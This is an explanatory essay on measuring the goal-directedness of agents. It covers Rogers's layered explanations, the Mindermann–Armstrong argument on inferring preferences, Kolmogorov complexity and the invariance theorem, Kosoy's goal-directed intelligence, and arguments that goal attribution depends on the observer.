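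This explanation is slightly more complex than "it wants to be trapped", but it also covers the visits to flowers and the trips back to the nest. It predicts that the wasp will ignore a trap with no food in it and will try to get out of one it has entered. It should therefore be the better explanation over a wide enough range of conditions. The layers help distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, but they don't show that the wasp is goal-directed, since a rule such as "fly towards the smell of sugar" also predicts that it will fly into the trap.

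### Choosing the base model

If we call a belief inaccurate, we are comparing it with our own model of the world, which may itself be wrong. In a footnote, Rogers imagines an observer who watches Shallow Green play many games and realises that it is expertly playing a slightly different game, in which it matters which knight is which and which way each one faces, and castling is a disadvantage. Shallow Green would have to ignore its opponents' moves that are illegal in this game. Once the observer adopts the new rules as the base model, they can describe Shallow Green as an expert with a simple goal instead of an incompetent chess player.

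Rogers responded with relativism about world models, the view that our verdict on an agent depends on which of many possible models we use to judge it. Rogers thought that even people who believe in a single correct model should check how their verdicts change between models, because theirs may be flawed.

The choice of base model also affects the complexity count. Rogers leaves out the base model's own complexity because it is the same for every explanation under comparison, which is reasonable while the model stays fixed. But Shallow Green's odd rules count as a complicated set of false beliefs if we start from ordinary chess, and add no complexity if we start from the variant. An observer who could choose the base model after seeing the behaviour could hide any amount of complexity in it. So we should either choose the model beforehand or count the complexity of any change to it.

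### When the planner replaces the goal

Rogers thought a problem in the reasoning layer might be a crux in understanding goal-directedness. We can describe imperfect reasoning as a small departure from the ideal pursuit of a goal, or by stating the rule of thumb the agent uses. The formalism doesn't require that rule to have much to do with the goal, so a description of what the agent is doing can, in Rogers's words, "completely overwrite the goal". Suppose we say that Shallow Green wants to win, and then add that it always chooses the move that leaves it with the most pieces. The second statement predicts every move by itself, and we could replace "win" with any other goal without changing the prediction.

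Rogers linked to Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, which describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another button. The agent may always have wanted to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes. It may always have wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch may change what it wants. All three accounts fit even the agent's complete algorithm.

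Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), gave the general argument. They were studying how a machine might infer a person's reward function from that person's behaviour. In their notation, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy, and the pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function fits any policy, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Three pairs show the extremes:

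- An optimiser takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to each action that π prescribes and 0 to all others.
- A perfect contrarian takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the optimiser's.
- An indifferent planner outputs π whatever the reward is, and the reward is always 0.

Simplicity does not rule out the strange pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits π, a short program can run its planner on its reward function to obtain π, and another short program can turn π into any of the three pairs above. These extra programs have a fixed length, however complicated π is, so all three pairs are within a constant of the lowest possible complexity. Similarly, any pair (p, R) has nearly the same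 complexity as (−p, −R), in which an agent wants the opposite and always plans backwards. A LessWrong commenter, in *it is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions*, described a physical version. A program that minimises a negated score looks anti-rational, but on hardware with the opposite sign convention, it lights up the same wires as the rational program.

The constant matters in small examples. The table of moves for the robot on nine cells took only 14.3 bits, so an extra program of a few dozen bits would outweigh any difference between explanations. The result is more informative about complicated agents such as people than about the toy worlds where Rogers hoped to compute a number.

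Rogers's default of perfect rationality favours the optimiser over the contrarian, because the contrarian departs from it. But that departure may add no more than a minus sign. The default does little to separate the optimiser from the indifferent planner, since the optimiser stores the whole policy in its goal and the planner stores it in its reasoning.

Rogers accepted that several explanations could be equally good, but it is hard to say how much each one depends on its goal. The optimiser and the contrarian depend on it completely and the indifferent planner not at all, but most explanations lie somewhere in between. One possible test, which Rogers did not propose, is to keep the planner fixed and change the goal. If we move the nine-cell robot's target from cell 5 to cell 2, an optimiser changes its move in four cells. A planner that uses the goal only in odd-numbered cells, and goes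 right in the others, changes its move in two. An indifferent planner changes none. The result is a matter of degree, as Rogers expected, but we can check it against behaviour only if we can change the agent's goal. Rogers planned to combine the equally good explanations into a single number but left open how.

### Whether Occam's razor is enough after all

Mindermann and Armstrong also argued for the conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human is considerably more complex than the strange ones. It has to record every bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and nobody has found a simple way to derive them from behaviour.

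A critic on LessWrong replied that these arguments need to show that there is a simpler way to generate the behaviour, but show only that the reasonable pair is complex. The shortest program that produces a person's policy might combine that person's real goals with their real way of planning. The strange pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain this program and add something to it. The critic did not believe this was true, but thought nobody had ruled it out.

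The critic also thought the argument proved too much, since we could use it against physics. We can split the history of the universe into an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens afterwards, and this split is nearly as simple as the best one. Yet most people trust Occam's razor to find the laws of nature.

Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, including what would happen under other conditions. A person's policy already gives us all such predictions, and no observation can check how we divide it into goals and planning. The reasonable pair also tells us which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Unless we can work that out from the policy in some simple way, the pair must contain extra information and so be longer. The critic objected that whether we can work it out simply was the point in dispute.

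The critic seems right that the paper leaves open which pair is the simplest. But even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, it may be only slightly simpler than the others. Another commenter pointed out that with many pairs of similar complexity, the right one is unlikely to be the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that we need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that we can't learn from behaviour.

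Readers of Armstrong's post thought such assumptions would be easy to find. One observed that a person who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich evidently did not want to stab himself, which rules out the contrarian. Another suggested requiring a simple goal that the agent is much better than chance at achieving. Armstrong agreed that one fact can eliminate any particular strange goal, but said many others would remain. The second suggestion would also bring competence back into the definition, since an agent that does worse than chance at a goal could not count as having it.

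### The four-part conjecture

Any behaviour fits some sufficiently complicated reward function, as Shah argued. Shimi suggested to Rogers that a simple goal could also explain any behaviour if the explainer model were contrived enough. Rogers extended this to all four layers, conjecturing that we can make any one of them complicated enough to explain the behaviour as accurately and powerfully as the base model allows, while keeping the other three as simple as possible.

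According to the first part, we can put all the complexity into the agent's false beliefs about how the world works. Rogers gave no proof, but this is easy to show for a policy that depends only on the current state. We can give the agent a model in which the action it takes always leads to the goal and every other action leads to a dead end, as long as the category of models includes such a model.

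The second part puts the complexity in the goal, and Shah's argument supports it. The fourth part puts the complexity in the agent's reasoning. Rogers said Armstrong's argument "more or less demonstrates" this part, since a planner that is indifferent to the goal can contain any policy.

The third part of Rogers's claim is that for any fixed base model and simple goal, limits on the agent's knowledge can explain any behaviour. The agent must understand how the world works and reason perfectly, but there is no limit on how confused it can be about which state it is in. Rogers gave no separate argument for this part, and a simple counterexample, not from the post, shows that this part is false as stated.

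The robot in a row of three rooms gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the charger in room 3. With six steps left, it can go right or left. The table shows the most reward it can still collect after each choice.

| Room the robot is in | If it goes right | If it goes left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

Going right is better in every room. If the robot assigns the three rooms probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expected advantage of going right is q₁ + 2q₂ + q₃. This equals 1 + q₂ because the probabilities add up to 1, so the advantage is always at least 1. Uncertainty about the room therefore cannot make going left optimal or even nearly optimal. A robot that always goes left must have a different goal, a false belief about what its actions do, or faulty reasoning. More generally, if one action is worse than another in every state, it is also worse under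 any mixture of states.

A weaker version of the third part is still true. Limits on knowledge can explain a behaviour if every action the agent takes is the best one in at least one state. We suppose that whenever the agent takes an action, it is certain it is in a state where that action is best. For example, suppose the robot's goal is to reach room 2 as soon as possible. Going right is best from room 1 and going left is best from room 3, so we can explain any sequence of moves by saying that the robot keeps changing its mind about where it is. Six moves require six such beliefs, which take as many bits as the moves themselves. We also have to let the robot ignore the evidence from its own movements. If its beliefs have to respond correctly to what it sees, limits on knowledge can explain fewer behaviours.

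Rogers expected the required complexity to be very similar in all four parts. Rogers also took the conjecture as support for comparing explanations at controlled levels of complexity, because if it were true, any sufficiently broad class of explanations could reach the same accuracy. The counterexample means that explanations that vary only the agent's knowledge aren't always a broad enough class. Rogers had said that the conjecture was not yet precise enough to prove, and that disproving a precise version would be more interesting.

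## Measuring the complexity of an explanation

To say that one goal is simpler than others, we first have to choose a language for writing them all down. Rogers showed why with two explanations that each predict a number from an input. The first multiplies the input by 8, and the second multiplies it by 3 twice. If the language has instructions for multiplying by 8 and by 3, the first explanation takes one step and the second takes two. If it can only multiply by 2 and by 3, the first takes three doublings, while the second still takes two steps and is now simpler.

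Rogers accepted some dependence on language, since we all find it easier to describe things we have words for, but it would be philosophically strange for a verdict on goal-directedness to depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. Rogers found no existing measure of complexity that suited. Several assume a model of computation, which goals don't obviously involve, and many describe how resource use grows over a sequence of problems, whereas Rogers wanted to measure one explanation at a time. On Shimi's advice, Rogers then looked at what the existing measures have in common.

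### A recipe for complexity

We start by choosing a class of things to measure, some simple building blocks, ways of combining the blocks, and a weight for each block and each combination. We also decide when two constructions count as the same thing. The complexity of a thing is the smallest total weight of any construction that produces it.

For example, multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million single-digit multiplications. Karatsuba's method needs about 17 times fewer. Any method that works puts an upper limit on the complexity, but to know the complexity itself, we have to prove that no method takes fewer steps.

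Rogers also compares a string of 46 digits that repeats 01 with an irregular string of 35 digits. The 46-digit string is more complex if we have to write one digit at a time, but much simpler if we can use a computer program, because "write 01 twenty-three times" produces it. Building blocks can be too powerful to be useful. If every algorithm has a complexity of 1, then so does every multiplication, however long the numbers are.

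Measuring strings by the programs that print them gives Kolmogorov complexity. Let U be a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. The complexity of a string s is the length of the shortest program p that makes U print s:

K_U(s) = min { length of p : U(p) = s }

### Changing the machine

The value depends on U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

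|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

The reason is that V can run programs written for U if we put an interpreter in front of them, and the interpreter has the same length for every s. Rogers stated the theorem for any pair of universal machines, but *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) restricts it to machines that are "additively optimal". A universal machine might accept programs only in a very wasteful code, such as long rows of 1s, and no interpreter of fixed length can make up for the waste.

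The constant hardly matters for a long sequence. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). A difference of 300 bits is 0.03% of the complexity of a random sequence of a million binary digits.

If a change of machine can shift each explanation's complexity by up to c, it can shift the gap between two explanations by up to 2c, and so could reverse any gap smaller than that. For the robot on nine cells, the gap between the goal and the table of moves was only 11.1 bits. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that c can be arbitrarily large in practice and that this greatly affects short strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given sequence there is a machine on which it has minimal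 complexity, so we can even choose the machine to get the answer we want. Rogers made the same observation. The theorem therefore does not prevent somebody from looking at individual goals and then picking a language that makes one of them come out simpler.

We can get rid of the constant by measuring how fast complexity grows along a sequence, instead of measuring the complexity of a single string. The complexity of the first n digits of a random stream grows in proportion to n on every machine, while that of a stream of zeros grows at most logarithmically. But this no longer measures what Rogers wanted to measure, because growth rates can't distinguish one fixed string from another. If we treat any string as a sequence that never changes, its complexity doesn't grow at all. To apply growth rates to an agent, we would need a series of ever larger worlds and a way to specify what the same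 agent does in each.

### Other ways to reduce arbitrariness

Rogers proposed several other remedies but acknowledged that measures always make fewer distinctions when they depend less on our choices.

We can derive the building blocks from the subject matter by taking the smallest set that generates everything in the class. If several sets are equally small, we measure each object with whichever set gives it the lowest complexity. This can make the measure trivial. For instance, any arrow in a plane can be one of the two basic arrows from which we build the rest, so every arrow has a complexity of 1. Extra conditions on the blocks can restore some distinctions, but then we have to justify the conditions.

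Another remedy is to describe whole sets of strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter programs, so at least one of these strings has a complexity of n or more. By the same count, fewer than one in a thousand can have a complexity below n − 10. These facts hold on every machine, but we can't use them to identify the complex strings.

Computer scientists often use broad classes, such as the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. This class is the same under most reasonable models of computation. It again applies only to families of problems, and it groups very different algorithms together.

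Finally, we can leave the complexity of each basic operation as a variable and work out how the answer depends on it. In Rogers's arithmetic example, let doubling have complexity a and tripling have complexity b. Multiplying by 8 then has complexity 3a and multiplying by 3 twice has complexity 2b, so multiplying by 8 is simpler exactly when b is more than 1.5a. We don't have to justify particular values, but we get a conditional answer instead of a number. Rogers expected measures that add up the complexities of the pieces to be entirely adequate for goal-directedness.

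### Complexity relative to something else

In Rogers's layered explanations, the agent's model of the world is an altered version of the observer's. We should therefore charge only for the alteration, and the August post examines how to do that. It distinguishes four ways of measuring the complexity of a string s when another string y, or some other help, is already available:

- Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it can read y as a free input. The program can use y as often as it likes.
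- Extension complexity applies when s begins with y, and is the length of the shortest program that produces the rest of s without reading y. If s doesn't begin with y, the complexity is infinite.
- Modification complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns y into s, when y is already on the machine's output tape. In the version Rogers discusses, the program can write and delete but can't read what is there.
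- Oracle complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces s on a machine with an extra power. In a single step, the machine can find out whether a string belongs to some set A, even if no ordinary program could work this out.

Suppose y is a random string of 1,000 digits. The table, which is not from Rogers, gives the rough complexity of three other strings, where "small" means the length of a short instruction.

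| String to build | Conditional | Extension | Modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| y followed by a 1 | small | small | small |
| y without its last digit | small | infinite | small |
| y written twice | small | about 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits |

An oracle can help as much as a copy of y. If A contains the opening segments of y, a short program can recover the whole string by querying the oracle to find one digit at a time.

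Rogers also worked out relative complexity for algebraic structures, and whole numbers are the simplest case. The building blocks are steps of +1 and −1, each costing 1. Starting from zero, reaching 7 costs 7 and reaching 10 costs 10. Starting from 5, reaching 7 costs 2 and reaching 10 costs 5. If we start from zero but add 5 as a building block costing 1, then 7 costs 3, as 5 + 1 + 1, and 10 costs 2, as 5 + 5. So whether 7 or 10 is simpler depends on whether 5 is the starting point or a building block.

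The weight given to the extra block also affects the complexity of a number. If the weight is 5 or more, the block doesn't lower the complexity of any number, so 7 and 10 are as complex as they were without it. If the weight is zero, a number's complexity is its distance from the nearest multiple of 5, so 7 has complexity 2 and 10 has complexity 0.

The same choice arises with beliefs. Suppose the observer has a detailed map of a building, and the agent wrongly believes there is an identical building next door. If we treat the map as an input that doesn't count towards complexity, this belief adds only the instruction to copy the map. If we instead treat it as a draft that we can change but not read, we have to write out the second building in full. An explanation that gives the agent true beliefs but a stranger goal might therefore be more complex than this one by the first method and simpler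 by the second.

The complexity of a change can also depend on its direction. Erasing a draft takes a short instruction, while writing it again from nothing may take a long one. If we measure the complexity of the agent's model by the length of the instructions for turning the observer's model into it, extra knowledge therefore adds more complexity than wholesale ignorance. A poorly informed observer would find a well-informed agent complicated, even if the agent's beliefs were all true.

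In March, Rogers proposed measuring the complexity of each layer relative to an oracle that computes the earlier layers without adding to the complexity. In the August post, Rogers sets out the alternatives but doesn't choose one or specify how much complexity the basic changes to a world model should add.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy's definition, which Rogers hoped to compute in toy examples, does make these choices. Let π be the agent's policy, U a utility function that represents a goal, and ζ a prior, meaning a set of initial beliefs about how the world will respond to the agent. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

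K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

"At least as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility, according to U and ζ. The Solomonoff prior, ζ₀, gives some probability to every computable world, and more to worlds with shorter programs. The divergence D_KL measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀. A policy therefore scores highly if the goal and beliefs that justify it are much simpler than every policy that does at least as well.

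This means that reward functions contrived to fit the behaviour give a g close to zero, because they are about as complex as π. A reader objected that any policy can be turned into such a function with little added complexity, so no policy would ever be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived function but not of every function, and g depends on the best one available.

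Kosoy at first thought that description length alone could not work, because "the best policy for U and ζ" describes the policy and is only a constant longer than the descriptions of U and ζ. For example, the table of moves for the robot on nine cells looks long when we list the entries, but a short program can print it from the goal, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low.

Kosoy's first solution was to replace K with a measure that also counts time and memory, both when the policy runs and when a program prepares it. It counts time logarithmically, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as storing an n-bit answer. This addresses the problem of long computations, which Rogers had put off. Kosoy later realised that K could work by itself. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so "the best policy" for it has a short description in words but need not have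 a short program.

Rogers asks whether something other than a goal explains the agent's behaviour better, while Kosoy asks whether a simpler policy could achieve as much. Their definitions give the same answer for the robot on nine cells. The rule that sends it towards cell 5 does as well as any policy can and is as short as the goal, so g is about zero for this goal. The definitions give different answers for an agent that tries and fails. A chess player that always loses scores badly on Kosoy's measure for the goal of winning, however hard it tries, because a trivially simple policy does just as well. False beliefs in ζ can account for some failures, but Kosoy's measure still depends on competence much more than Rogers wanted.

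Kosoy also intended the divergence to penalise contrived beliefs, but the penalty seems too weak in the formula as written. For example, ζ could be an even mixture of ζ₀ and one invented world in which any departure from π leads to disaster. This mixture gives every possibility at least half the probability that ζ₀ does, so the divergence is at most 1 bit, however elaborate the invented world is. If we swapped the two priors in the divergence, the penalty for being certain of that world would be about as many bits as it takes to describe it.

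Computing the score in toy examples would also be harder than Rogers hoped. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and Kosoy listed the difficulty of evaluating g among the open problems. Changing the universal machine changes g by at most a constant, but in a toy world that constant may be larger than the score. An infinite score wouldn't depend on the machine, but only a policy that no program can compute could receive one.

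### Whether an objective measure is possible

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that better formulas will not remove this dependence on the observer. Rogers had already accepted some of their premises in 2022.

Rajcic and Søgaard build on Dennett's intentional stance. They hold that two observers can attribute different goals to a system and both be right, as long as each predicts well in their own setting. This is close to Rogers's relativism about world models. Rogers complained in August that people too often treat complexity as an intrinsic property of whatever they are studying.

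Rogers could also accept that different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, and that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse searches for cheese but is aware only that it wants something yellow. Rogers's layers can describe this mouse, because its goal can be cheese in the observer's model and something yellow in the mouse's own model.

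Rogers also hoped to escape the premise that behavioural measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. If a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none, every path is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. A layered explanation can include the mouse's belief that there is cheese, and so predict a search, which we can tell apart from a random walk.

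The paper's harder case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the mouse knows this, the goal of reaching the black hole doesn't help predict its movements. Rogers's approach would measure no goal-directedness, which seems right for a measure based on behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how we can tell a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it in under a certain time. Rogers's criteria give a partial answer. The time limit makes the goal more complex, so we should include it only if it improves our predictions, for example by explaining why the player hurries between points. But how complex a goal is depends on the language used to describe it, which is the dependence Rogers most wanted to limit. In a language with words only for particular cheeses, "mozzarella" would be simpler than "cheese",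 which could only be expressed as a long list.

The remaining premise concerns agents that respond to each other. Two mice can smell the same cheese and watch each other move. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, and the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rogers ran into the same difficulty with games such as liar's dice, wrote that it is hard to include models of other agents in a model of the world, and left the matter for later. This is a serious practical obstacle but weak support for the paper's conclusion, because perfect play in chess is also too hard to compute and yet doesn't depend on who is watching.

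Experiments can settle some disagreements between observers. Arghal and colleagues cite a result that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if we see everything relevant and can design new environments, and if the agent optimises perfectly and generalises perfectly to those environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Rajcic and Søgaard accept measurement provided that researchers state their assumptions and use each method only where it fits, but they would rather simulate many agents together and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises.

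Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a similar case about agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They argue that we can measure agency only relative to a frame, which settles where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use when judging what causes its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can pass for one with the goal of setting it to 20°, unless some further principle rules that goal out. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They suggest we might choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Rogers's criteria could serve as the principle that rules out goals like the thermostat's, but we need to choose a language and a base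 model before we can apply them.

A measure can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer, and a simple rule converts one answer into the other. The invariance theorem is a weaker result of this kind for complexity, since it limits how much the answer can change when we change the machine. Rogers has no comparable result for a change of base model. The chess example suggests that such a change can have a large effect, because the same program goes from a bad player to an expert when the observer adopts different rules.
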